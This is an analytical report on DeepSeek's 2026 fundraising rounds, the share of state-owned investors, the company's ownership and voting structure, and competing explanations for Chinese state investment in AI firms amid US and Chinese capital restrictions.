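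The round soon restarted on a larger scale. Several people involved told the magazine Caijing that DeepSeek now wanted 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion and planned to sign in late August, according to JRJ's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026). ET Net, citing Bloomberg, wrote that DeepSeek later raised the target to 80 billion and ended up with about 100 billion. Two people confirmed that final figure to Reuters, in a 22 October report carried by The Standard (2026). The report came two days after news that the United States had banned DeepSeek in its federal agencies.

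The Information published the most detailed account, *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, at the end of October. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (智东西), the article put the total at 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors. Tencent invested 10 billion yuan, as it had in the first round. CATL and its chairman together also invested 10 billion yuan, twice their first-round sum.

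Two people told The Information that DeepSeek raised its target because servers had become more expensive in China. During the four months of fundraising, the Chinese price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries. The price rise explains only part of the increase in the target, because servers that cost 50 billion yuan at the old price would have cost about 63 billion at the new one. DeepSeek also wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst, and enough investors were willing to fund them.

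### What the company register shows

On 17 November, DeepSeek's entry in the company register gained one new shareholder, a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, which holds 17.265% of the company. The partnership had just admitted 31 new partners, the outside investors in the round. Its general partner is Liang's company Hangzhou Chengce, which also runs the first-round partnership.

DeepSeek has not disclosed the terms of the round (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, 2026). Most reports give a post-money valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, or about $92 billion, but ET Net's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026) gives 607.8 billion yuan.

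DeepSeek's registered capital suggests a valuation slightly below the usual figure of 615.5 billion yuan. It rose from 16,447,496 to 19,918,707 yuan, according to ITHome (IT之家), so the new shares make up 17.43% of the company. If investors paid 105.5 billion yuan for them, the company was worth about 605.5 billion after the investment and 500 billion before it, which matches the pre-money valuation Caijing's sources had given. The 615.5 billion figure differs from 605.5 billion by one digit and may be a copying error.

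The Information reported that the AI fund had invested another 1 billion yuan. The fund seems to have bought directly again, outside Liang's partnerships. Hangzhou Chengyan took all but about 32,200 yuan of the new registered capital. At the price of the round, that remainder would have cost about 980 million yuan, which is the sum the AI fund paid in June.

If so, it now holds about 0.39% of DeepSeek, up from 0.28%. Without the second purchase, the new shares would have diluted its stake to 0.23%. It could have stayed at 0.28% for about 300 million yuan, so it chose to increase its stake slightly.

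Liang's share of DeepSeek's value fell from 81.65% to 67.4%, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026), but his control of the votes hardly changed. His own shares and those of the three partnerships he runs add up to about 99.6%, and the AI fund holds the rest.

### From 2% to 27%

State-owned investors supplied about 27% of the second round and 2% of the first, by The Information's count. The 27% figure can be checked against the register, because STAR Market Daily published each partner's percentage of Hangzhou Chengyan. Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for its 9.5653%, so each percentage point is worth about 1.05 billion. On that basis, China Mobile and the brokerage CITIC Securities each invested 8 billion, which matches the amounts in UDN's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*.

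The table lists the investors from the most clearly state-owned to the most doubtful. The last column is a running total.

| Investor | Share of Hangzhou Chengyan | Sum (billion yuan) | Running share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI fund | None (direct holding) | 1.0 | 0.9% |
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 | 8.5% |
| Fund linked to China Life | 4.78% | 5.0 | 13.3% |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 | 16.1% |
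| CICC, an investment bank (two vehicles) | 1.91% | 2.0 | 18.0% |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8.0 | 25.6% |
| Fund linked to SMIC | 1.60% | 1.7 | 27.2% |
| Legend Capital | 2.87% | 3.0 | 30.0% |
| Shixi Capital | 3.35% | 3.5 | 33.3% |

The Information's 27% matches the running total up to and including the SMIC-linked fund, and its 18.8% for both rounds together matches to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The Information therefore probably counted that fund as state money, although counting another investor of similar size instead would give nearly the same result.

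How CITIC Securities is classified makes the largest difference. Its biggest shareholder is a state group that owns well under half of it, so a definition that required majority ownership would exclude it. Most Chinese coverage treats it as state-backed. Zheng (郑, 2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, lists it beside China Mobile, China Telecom and CICC. CITIC Securities was preparing DeepSeek's stock-market listing, so it had a strong commercial reason to buy shares whatever the government wanted.

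Legend Capital is harder to classify. According to ET Net, it belongs to Legend Holdings, the group behind the computer maker Lenovo. The state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences has long been the group's largest shareholder. Shixi Capital is a private firm and is in the table only because its fund may contain money from CXMT, a memory-chip company with state shareholders. A third of the round is therefore a generous upper estimate for the investors in the register.

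World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* says only that state money exceeded a fifth. Most of the definitions in the table would support that.

None of these counts includes state money inside private funds. Monolith invested 7.5 billion yuan through a fund with 13 listed companies among its backers, according to STAR Market Daily. The largest shareholder in one of them, Zijin Mining, is a county government's company. The first-round figure of 2% also leaves out indirect state holdings. Monolith's earlier fund had state investors, and the Securities Times reported that several big state banks had acquired small indirect interests through the National Green Development Fund.

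The comparison with June also slightly overstates the change, because Liang put 20 billion yuan into the first round and apparently nothing into the second. The state's share of outside money still rose from about 3% to 27%.

### Shares without votes

Chinese state companies accepted the same terms Tencent had in June. Their money went into Liang's partnership, and they received no votes in DeepSeek, according to Zheng. China Mobile's share of the partnership gives it a claim on about 1.3% of DeepSeek's value, more than three times the AI fund's stake, but unlike the AI fund, it can't vote at a shareholders' meeting.

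The state investors listed in the table down to SMIC together have a claim on about 5% of DeepSeek. Only the AI fund's 0.39% carries votes. Even if they had all held their shares directly and voted together, they would have been far short of the one-tenth needed to call an extraordinary meeting.

Some investors asked for better terms through fund managers and were mostly refused any negotiation, a person familiar with the deal told STAR Market Daily. Investors also received limited information about the company. DeepSeek vetted each fund's backers and rejected at least one that several fund managers had wanted.

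At least one state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from holding shares through a partnership like Liang's, according to a single source cited by STAR Market Daily. The newspaper did not name the investor, and it is unclear how many others had the same rule.

China Mobile and China Telecom evidently faced no such obstacle, so there is no general ban on state money in such partnerships. The AI fund holds its shares directly either because its own rules are stricter or because it asked for better terms and got them.

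New investors could face a lock-up of three years this time instead of five, according to Tencent Tech's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026), which described the change as a way to meet listing requirements. The first-round lock-up ends early if DeepSeek lists before the five years are up, according to the financial news outlet Caiwen (财闻). Early accounts of the deal left out this condition, which may allow Tencent to sell well before 2031.

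### SMIC and CXMT

The reported investors included SMIC and CXMT, two of China's most important chipmakers. The Big Fund owns part of both, so it gained an additional but weak connection to DeepSeek through each company.

SMIC invested through a fund linked to its investment arm. The fund holds 1.5974% of Hangzhou Chengyan, a stake that cost about 1.7 billion yuan and corresponds to 0.28% of DeepSeek. Such funds often manage other people's money too, so SMIC's own contribution may have been smaller. The Big Fund is SMIC's third-largest shareholder, but even a 10% stake in SMIC would give it less than 0.03% of DeepSeek through this fund.

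CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Its chairman, Zhu Yiming, also controls the chip designer GigaDevice. Zhu turned to the city of Hefei after a 6.5-billion-yuan plan to buy another memory company failed, and an agreement with a city investment company led to CXMT's creation, according to 21st Century Business Review. The Big Fund had already acquired a third of Changxin Xinqiao, a company in the CXMT group. It also held just under 9% of CXMT itself before the July 2026 listing, according to CXMT's prospectus.

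CXMT is not on the partnership's list of 31 partners, but two other investors connected with Zhu are. They are GigaDevice, with 1.4348%, and a fund run by Shixi Capital, which GigaDevice helped to found. Together they paid almost exactly 5 billion yuan, the sum in the headline of ChinaVenture's *朱一明做VC，给DeepSeek准备了50亿* (2026) two months earlier. If CXMT invested, it probably did so through Shixi's fund. STAR Market Daily reported that some industrial companies could take part only by first joining a fund of this kind.

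Both chipmakers had business reasons to invest. Large models need a lot of memory, and 21st Century Business Review interpreted Zhu's investment as insurance for future demand. Funds in Liang's High-Flyer group had already put about 175 million yuan into CXMT's July share offering, and had a paper gain of more than 800 million yuan after the first day. No report attributes either chipmaker's investment to a request from the Big Fund.

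September reports also named a state investment platform from Hefei as a participant. No partner on the November list can be identified as that platform. It may have dropped out or invested through one of the funds.

### The AI fund at Moonshot and Kling

Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July at a valuation of $35 billion, having originally wanted $1 billion to $2 billion. Drawing on Bloomberg, Min (민, 2026) wrote in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun that the national AI fund was reportedly a major investor. Sina lists the fund as the round's lead investor.

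If Sina is right, the fund led a round for Moonshot, one of DeepSeek's closest rivals, about a month after failing to lead DeepSeek's in June. The fund's youth and preference for small investments would then not explain that failure well. But the evidence is thin, because neither source reports how much the fund contributed. Even a fifth of the Moonshot round would have cost the fund more than 4.5 billion yuan, nearly as much as all the spending Sina could trace for it over 21 months.

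The fund's next investment is much better documented because a listed company had to report it. On 31 August the video app operator Kuaishou announced that the fund would invest 1.4 billion yuan in Kling, its video-generation subsidiary, for a stake of about 1.14%. That values Kling at roughly 123 billion yuan. At DeepSeek's June valuation, the same money would have bought 0.4% of DeepSeek.

The fund joined an existing investment agreement as an additional investor, according to the summary of the announcement in TMTPost's *快手：国家人工智能基金向北京可灵注入现金资本14亿元*. Others had therefore already negotiated the main terms. The fund also received a redemption right, which lets it sell its stake back under agreed conditions. Investors often ask for this right in case a company never lists. Neither TMTPost nor TechNode's *Kuaishou's Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) gives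 the conditions or the buyback price.

| Investment | Sum (billion yuan) | Stake | Fund's role | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, June | 0.98 | 0.28% | Small participant | Direct holding with a vote; reportedly no lock-up |
| Moonshot, July | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Major investor, possibly lead | Undisclosed |
| Kling, August | 1.4 | About 1.14% | Joined an existing agreement | Redemption right |
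| DeepSeek, second round | About 1 | About 0.16% more | Small participant | Apparently another direct holding |

The redemption right is probably worth more to the fund than its vote in DeepSeek. If Kling does badly, the right may let the fund recover money it would otherwise lose, provided whoever owes the payment can afford it. No account of the DeepSeek deals mentions a similar protection.

Charoen Pokphand Robot, which joined the Kling agreement on the same day as the fund, also received a redemption right and paid the same price per unit of registered capital. The fund was therefore treated like an ordinary investor at Kling, whereas at DeepSeek it got terms that Tencent could not get.

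Wei Wei added nothing about these deals at the industry ministry's press conference on 19 October, naming no companies and giving no total (Caixin, *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家*, 2026).

According to TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*, Wei told an industry conference in Beijing that the ministry would use the fund to encourage investment by "social capital", an official term for money from outside the government. DeepSeek and Moonshot needed little help attracting such money, since both raised far more than they had first sought.

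### The planned Shanghai listing

In July, DeepSeek began preparing to list on a mainland exchange. It was talking to accountants and banks and planned to finish its financial statements by the end of December. It would apply to list in late 2026 or early 2027, depending on the accounts, and aimed to start trading in 2027, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*.

On 9 September Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). JRJ reported that CITIC was examining the company but that the two had not yet signed the formal agreement that begins supervised preparation for a listing.

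The second round would value DeepSeek at more than 700 times its annual revenue, based on its pace in the first seven months of 2026. Tencent Tech reports revenue of 475 million yuan and a net loss of 715 million yuan for that period.

Market conditions also worsened in November. Shares in Zhipu, which trades as Z.AI, had fallen more than 85% from their June peak, and MiniMax dropped below its issue price, according to The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). CXMT's shares also performed poorly. The Financial Times reported that China's securities regulator had informally told investment banks of a pause in new listings.

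Reports differ on how much this has delayed DeepSeek's listing. In mid-November STAR Market Daily still described a plan to start the listing process before the end of the year. Later that month The Straits Times reported that DeepSeek was considering a listing in early 2027. Moonshot was preparing to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, after another private round at a valuation of about $50 billion.

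DeepSeek's register entry changed again on 24 November. According to ITHome, the company added telecommunications services and import and export to its permitted business, and filed a revised charter and a change of investors. ITHome did not say what had changed among the investors.

A listing application would make the state's holdings easier to measure, because mainland prospectuses identify state-owned shareholders. It could also reduce the value of the AI fund's special terms. Under mainland rules, shares bought in the year before an application normally cannot be sold for three years after purchase. If DeepSeek applied in early 2027, this restriction would probably cover all the shares the fund has bought, despite any exemption Liang had given it.

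## What the bid says about Chinese industrial policy

Commentators explained the state funds' interest in DeepSeek in four main ways. Some thought China was extending its industrial policy from chips to the models that run on them. Others thought the state was endorsing DeepSeek with a small investment so that private investors would supply the rest. Commentators also suggested that the stake could be a way to monitor a strategically important company, or to replace American money that Washington and Beijing were both trying to keep out.

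No official has explained the bid, so the best available test is to compare what each possible explanation predicts with what state investors did in 2026. More than one explanation may be right, since the finance ministry, the industry ministry and the AI fund's managers could all have supported the investment for different reasons.

### From chips to models

The Financial Times wrote in its May report that the Big Fund's backing would promote a Chinese ecosystem of models, software and chips that could keep China competitive as American export controls tightened. It also quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had called the release of a DeepSeek model on Huawei's chips first "a horrible outcome for our nation". Huang feared that AI models around the world would come to run best on non-American hardware.

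The Next Web concluded that China had been answering the export controls mainly by trying to make better chips, and would now also finance developers that could produce leading models without Nvidia's best chips. In this view, DeepSeek is useful because it needs fewer good chips, whereas in the Financial Times's view it is useful as a customer for Chinese chips.

State funds have bought into several model developers, as one would expect either way. The national AI fund has invested in iFlytek, DeepSeek and Kling, and reportedly in Moonshot. Funds linked to SMIC and to CXMT's chairman joined DeepSeek's second round, which gave two chipmaking groups a financial interest in the company's success.

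But the policy had already widened by January 2025, when Big Fund III agreed to finance the AI fund. The bid applied that wider policy to an unusually famous company, so it is weak evidence of a new policy decision in 2026.

Official statements from 2025 also gave language models no special priority. Zhang Jianhua of the industry ministry called the AI fund "national-level patient capital", money that can wait many years for a return. He emphasised embodied AI, which had just appeared in the central government's annual work report for the first time. Local plans also emphasised robotics. In February 2025 the city of Beijing announced a 15-year fund of 100 billion yuan for AI and robotics, and Shenzhen planned one of 10 billion, according to zhangxinyue. Judging by these plans, the next large investment was at least as likely to go to a robot maker as to DeepSeek.

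Chips still receive most of the industrial-policy money. The 60 billion yuan for the AI fund is about 17% of Big Fund III's registered capital, and the AI fund's June investment in DeepSeek was less than a tenth of what the Big Fund had put into Yangtze Memory in a single purchase. Kaidi Gao, an analyst at PitchBook, told Lazarus that the Chinese state knows it can't match Nvidia and the other AI giants, so it invests where its money can most readily help, such as in chips, computing infrastructure and hardware.

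Most of the state money in DeepSeek's second round came from phone companies, financial firms and an insurer's fund. China Mobile and China Telecom sell computing services and could profit from a partnership with DeepSeek. Their investments may serve industrial policy, but they would also make commercial sense without it.

The evidence that state shareholders are tying DeepSeek to Chinese chips is weaker still. DeepSeek had prepared V4 for Huawei's processors before any state fund owned a share. According to the Financial Times, that work concerned inference, which means running the model to answer users, and Huawei's chips may be less suitable for training. None of the main accounts of either round mentions a promise to buy Chinese hardware. DeepSeek reportedly raised its autumn fundraising target because the price of servers containing Nvidia chips had risen, so some of the state's money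 may pay for American hardware.

A drawback of patient capital is that an investor prepared to wait 13 years may put little pressure on a company to earn money. This is a more serious problem for smaller companies in which a state fund is the main investor than for DeepSeek, where the AI fund has too few votes to impose commercial discipline or to relax it. Tencent has ordinary commercial motives and gave up its votes too. DeepSeek has concentrated on training leading models and has done little to sell them, as the Financial Times noted, but if it lacks discipline, the cause is Liang's control, which he had before the state invested.

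### State endorsement and private money

A small stake makes more sense if its purpose was to endorse DeepSeek. The Next Web argued that a state-backed investor usually brings access to government customers and some regulatory protection, and that its presence marks a company as strategically important. Other investors should then be willing to pay more, or to invest when they otherwise wouldn't have. The industry ministry has similarly described the AI fund as a way to encourage investment from outside the government.

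Beraja and colleagues provide the best data on whether this happens. They traced money from 1,863 Chinese government funds into companies, through as many as four layers of other funds. The government funds had $912 billion in total capital by mid-2023 and invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies. To compare companies, the researchers counted the software each had produced before and after it received investment.

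State funds chose companies with weaker records. At the time of investment, the average privately backed company had produced about three times as much software as the average state-backed one. The state-backed companies then grew faster, increasing their output by around 500% by the end of 2023, although the privately backed ones still produced more in total. Part of that difference in growth is probably due to the state-backed companies' lower starting point.

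In the data, 4,115 AI companies had both state and private investors. The state invested first in about 71% of them. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when the state's money had come through another fund. Beraja and colleagues infer that private investors respond more to the government's choice of company than to its money. The response was also stronger when a company had little software for investors to judge it by.

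The order of investment doesn't prove that the earlier investor attracted the later one. State funds may invest first in companies that private investors would have found anyway. Beraja and colleagues also acknowledge that private investors may follow the state for political connections and the opportunities for corruption they can bring.

The AI fund bought its DeepSeek shares directly, and in these data private investors tend to follow direct investments of this kind. In most other respects DeepSeek is far from typical. Anyone could judge its models by using them. It is based in Hangzhou, a rich city with plenty of private investors, whereas government funds matter most in poorer provinces that have few. The researchers identified AI companies by searching company registrations for terms such as "big data" and "automation", which turned up about 1.4 million firms, and their data end more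 than a year before DeepSeek became famous. An average over such companies is a poor guide to one that investors were competing to fund.

The order of events at DeepSeek also counts against the idea that state backing served as an endorsement for private investors. Tencent and Alibaba were in talks before the first report that a state fund might lead the round, and the large state investors invested only in the autumn, after private investors had supplied nearly all of the outside money in June.

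An endorsement might still have influenced investors, even if the order of investment wouldn't show it. Tencent agreed to leave 10 billion yuan in DeepSeek for up to five years without a vote, and its main worry may have been political. Having a central fund as a shareholder is some reassurance that the government wants DeepSeek to succeed, and a 0.28% stake may reassure as well as 3% would. This is a guess, since no investor has said publicly that it influenced their decision.

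Any endorsement must be weighed against the risk of misallocation, where the state puts money where it does less good than it would elsewhere. If private investors would have bought the same shares, state money adds little to what DeepSeek can spend. This objection to the June investment is strong because DeepSeek had more willing investors than it wanted. It applies less clearly to the second round, since DeepSeek kept raising its target and might not have reached 105.5 billion yuan without the state companies. But a fund that says it invests early and small would make better use of its money by backing a company that private investors have overlooked. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* notes that, more broadly, it is uncertain whether the innovation that government funds produce is worth what they spend.

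### Do Chinese firms want the state's money?

A company may have a state investor because it preferred one or because no one else offered, and data on completed investments can't separate the two. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) uses an experiment to isolate the preference.

In late 2019, 688 fund managers took part in an experiment run with Zero2IPO, a Chinese data company that introduces investors to fund managers. Each manager rated 20 profiles of imaginary investors from 1 to 10 by how much they would like to work with that investor. Details in the profiles were randomized, including the investor's size, headquarters and links to the government. Zero2IPO promised to use the managers' answers to introduce them to real investors, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

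The average rating was about 6.4. The table gives the change in rating when a profile mentioned a link to the government.

| Investor's link | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Any level of government | −0.114 |
| Central government | −0.327 |
| Provincial government | −0.112 |
| Local government | +0.105 (not statistically significant) |

These effects are modest. Ratings typically differed from the average by about 2 points, and even a link to the central government moved them by only about a sixth of that. Colonnelli and colleagues nevertheless calculate that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of investment to avoid a government-linked investor. The dislike came from private managers, especially those with the best results. Managers partly owned by the government showed no such dislike.

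The most likely reason is interference. When 361 of the managers were surveyed again in 2021, they ranked political interference in decisions as the main disadvantage of government money, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*. The main advantage was better support from local governments, which may be why the penalty didn't apply to local money.

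The experiment tested how fund managers choose whose money to manage, which differs from how a company chooses its shareholders. The managers were also rating profiles on a screen, with no contract to negotiate. Still, the results resemble DeepSeek's behaviour. DeepSeek was a successful private firm whose founder disliked interference, and the bidder was a central government fund. The results suggest that this combination would produce the most reluctance.

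The managers couldn't change the investor's terms, but Liang could, and he offered most investors a partnership without votes. If interference was his main objection to state money, that arrangement should have removed much of that objection. DeepSeek then accepted about 27 billion yuan from state-owned investors without voting rights in the autumn, which fits that explanation, though it also wanted much more money by then. Stanford SCCEI warns that state investors may fail to attract the best firms, but they did invest in DeepSeek, mostly on the founder's terms.

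Colonnelli and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, asking 312 investors to rate hypothetical fund managers. Managers who already had government investors scored about 0.65 points higher, the largest effect of any trait tested. Because the researchers assigned this trait at random, the result is better evidence that a state backer attracts other investors than the order of investments in Beraja and colleagues' data is.

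Together, the two halves of the experiment suggest that a small state stake might suit a founder, because other investors like to see the state involved but the founder would rather it had little influence. The investment of 980 million yuan made the state a shareholder in DeepSeek while leaving Liang's control almost unchanged. Whether Liang thought of it this way is unknown, and DeepSeek had so many willing investors that it needed the state's involvement less than most companies would.

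The same research strengthens the misallocation objection. In records from 2015 to 2019, fund managers with some government ownership earned lower annual returns than private ones, by roughly 10 to 17 percentage points depending on which other factors the researchers accounted for. This result and the fast growth that Beraja and colleagues found can both be true because the measures differ, and a company can write a lot of software without making its investors much money. Government-owned managers may also accept lower returns in exchange for jobs or local development. The AI fund's manager has published too little to compare its results with either study.

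### A shareholding as a form of oversight

The Next Web expected state backing to come with demands. A state-backed lead investor might want DeepSeek to follow Chinese content controls closely, keep data in China and favour domestic customers. The Next Web also questioned whether DeepSeek could keep giving its models away.

If the fund wanted oversight, it should have sought a way to learn about decisions early and influence them. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, describe how the state does this at other companies without owning a majority. They examined 15 companies that the science ministry named as national AI champions between 2017 and 2019, and found that the state owned an average of 6.17% of each. That average overstates the typical stake, because ten of the companies had no state ownership and one, the camera maker Hikvision,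 accounted for nearly half of the total.

Where the state does own a minority stake, it exerts influence largely through the board. When China Mobile bought into iFlytek, it gained a seat on the board of directors and another on the supervisory board, which monitors the directors. iFlytek also created a strategy committee, which advises on major investments and research priorities and includes a director nominated by China Mobile. A Shenzhen state company owns 5.29% of the insurer Ping An, and the state company's chairman sits on both Ping An's board and its strategy committee. Ping An said it had adopted all the committee members' suggestions in 2024.

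Cheng and Lim conclude that the state influences strategy while founders and managers run the business. They note that they worked from public documents and can't see every channel of influence. A board seat alone also doesn't show that the state changed a company's decisions, and the iFlytek and Ping An examples don't include a decision that the company would otherwise have made differently.

State investors' combined claim on DeepSeek, about 5%, is close to the average for the 15 champions, but they have almost no votes and no reported board seat, so their position is much weaker than China Mobile's at iFlytek. A seat would also give them less influence than at a company with no dominant owner, where a state director may be able to win over the other directors. Liang controls almost every vote at DeepSeek, so a state director there would mainly have to persuade him.

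Oversight therefore does not explain the June deal well. The May bid is harder to judge, because a lead investor could have asked for an arrangement like China Mobile's. The AI fund's direct holding is the best evidence that it wanted some oversight of the company, but audit rules could explain the holding equally well.

### Control without shares

Chinese officials can influence DeepSeek without being shareholders, which weakens the case that they bought shares for control. Many Chinese founders have formal political ties. The heads of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have held positions in the national legislature or its main political advisory body. Cheng and Lim cite a study of China's 100 largest private companies in which only five founders or controlling owners had no formal connection to the party or state.

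The government is also a demanding customer. Cheng and Lim describe a contract under which the facial-recognition company Yitu supplied a railway police force. Yitu had to hand over the source code and technical documents it had written for the project without keeping copies, and return the police's data and delete it from its own systems. A shareholder with 0.28% could not make such demands of DeepSeek. The Next Web expected state investment to bring DeepSeek more government business, but any agency could buy its services on such conditions without the AI fund's help.

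Proposed export rules would reach further than the bid. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, whose export they planned to restrict or ban, according to China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Tech Exports, Including AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* (2026). The ministries proposed to ban exports of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents meant for uses such as defence. Models with more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, could also face restrictions. The commerce ministry said the reasons were national security, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control.

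The Next Web described DeepSeek's V4 as a trillion-parameter model, so a successor could plausibly exceed the limit. If the final rules treat publishing a model as exporting it, officials could stop DeepSeek from giving its largest models away. Liang is the only shareholder with enough votes to block such a release.

Separate rules that took effect on 1 June 2026 let the authorities review overseas investments and technology transfers on national security grounds. The rules also cover services such as sending technical experts abroad or training people there, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). A company could therefore need approval to send researchers abroad as well as to invest there.

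Cheng and Lim suggest some reasons why the state often keeps its stakes small when it has these other powers. Private managers can act faster than a state company, and low state ownership can help a Chinese company avoid suspicion or sanctions abroad. Low state ownership has not helped DeepSeek much in the United States, which banned it from federal agencies in October despite the AI fund's tiny share. Faster decisions are probably the better reason to leave Liang in charge.

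### Replacing foreign capital

American pension funds and university endowments supplied much of the venture capital for Chinese technology companies for about two decades, according to Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal*. Lazarus argued that the United States and China were now both cutting off this money, and linked the change to the growth of state investment. If state funds are replacing American money, they should be most active in companies that would otherwise have raised it.

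The American limits began with an order that President Biden signed in August 2023. The Treasury turned it into regulations, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, which took effect on 2 January 2025. They cover Chinese companies working on chips, quantum technology and AI. According to the White House's *Addressing U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the purpose was to prevent China from advancing in technologies critical to modernising its military. The concern included the benefits that come with an investment, such as advice and contacts, as well as the money.

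U.S. regulations on investment in China ban the American investments that pose the greatest security risk and require investors to notify the Treasury of less risky ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* explains that the government doesn't review deals case by case. Investors must therefore work out for themselves which rule applies. For an AI company, that depends on what its systems can do and how it trained them. So Lazarus's statement that the United States had banned its investors from backing Chinese AI companies was too broad.

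It may soon be closer to the truth. The COINS Act, part of the 2026 defence bill, wrote the programme into law and requires the Treasury to issue new or updated regulations by 13 March 2027, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). The existing regulations stay in force until then. The Treasury published its draft on 22 October 2026, and the public can comment until 7 December. The draft would end investors' option of merely reporting investments in AI systems, which it renames "super intelligence systems", according to Stan's *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (2026).

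China's limits are less formal. Bloomberg reported on 24 April 2026 that agencies including the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning body, had told several private technology companies in recent weeks to refuse American capital unless the government explicitly approved it. Its sources named Moonshot and StepFun. Regulators had also decided that ByteDance shouldn't approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission. Lazarus wrote that the commission had instructed ByteDance too, but Reuters corrected its account of this from "told" to "decided on".

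No Chinese official confirmed the report, according to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*. The requirement is therefore known only through anonymous sources, and it is unclear whether companies not named in the report, including DeepSeek, received it.

| | American regulations | Reported Chinese requirement |
|---|---|---|
| In effect | From 2 January 2025 | By April 2026 |
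| Who must comply | American investors | Certain Chinese technology companies |
| What they must do | Avoid some investments and report others | Refuse American money without approval |
| Official text | Published | None reported |

The Chinese requirement was a reaction to Manus, a company registered in Singapore whose Chinese founders had built an AI agent. The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in its parent company in 2025, which prompted a US Treasury inquiry. Manus then moved its staff from China to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion. Critics in China complained that the country was losing valuable technology. Beijing opened an investigation, barred two of the founders from leaving the country and eventually blocked the sale.

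Beijing also restricted Hong Kong listings by companies that run Chinese businesses through a parent registered abroad, a structure that had long helped them raise foreign money. Bloomberg reported that StepFun was unwinding its overseas entities as a result. DeepSeek did not need to restructure because it was a mainland company.

The main problem with explaining the DeepSeek bid as state money replacing foreign capital is that the company had never taken any outside capital. American investors might have joined the 2026 rounds if both the American and Chinese governments had allowed it, but Liang and private Chinese investors supplied nearly all of the June money. Neither government's limits cover European or Gulf money that has no American connection, and at least one investor with Middle Eastern backing was interested in DeepSeek. That investor's absence from the final list probably had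 more to do with whom Liang wanted than with the limits.

The American regulations also came too late to explain state investment in general. The government was already the largest investor in Chinese venture capital and private equity in 2015–19, contributing about six times as much as private investors, according to Stanford SCCEI. PitchBook's count of government-linked AI deals began rising long before 2025. Total investment in Chinese AI companies fell from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $10 billion or $11 billion a year starting in 2024, Lazarus reported. Much of that fall therefore came before the regulations took effect, although investors may have held back in anticipation.

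The explanation is more plausible for DeepSeek's second round because of the round's size. DeepSeek raised about $23 billion over its two rounds, roughly as much as all Chinese AI companies had raised in the peak year of 2021. Private Chinese investors might have struggled to provide so much in six months while also financing DeepSeek's rivals. American funds could once have supplied part of it. Without them, large state companies were among the few investors able to put in several billion yuan each. Even so, private investors supplied most of the money.

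Moonshot is a more convincing case of state money replacing foreign money. The national AI fund reportedly became a major investor about three months after news broke that the planning commission had told Moonshot to refuse American money. But Moonshot raised far more than it first sought, so other investors were available. The amount of foreign money the state replaced can't be determined without knowing how much the fund contributed and which American investors would have taken part.
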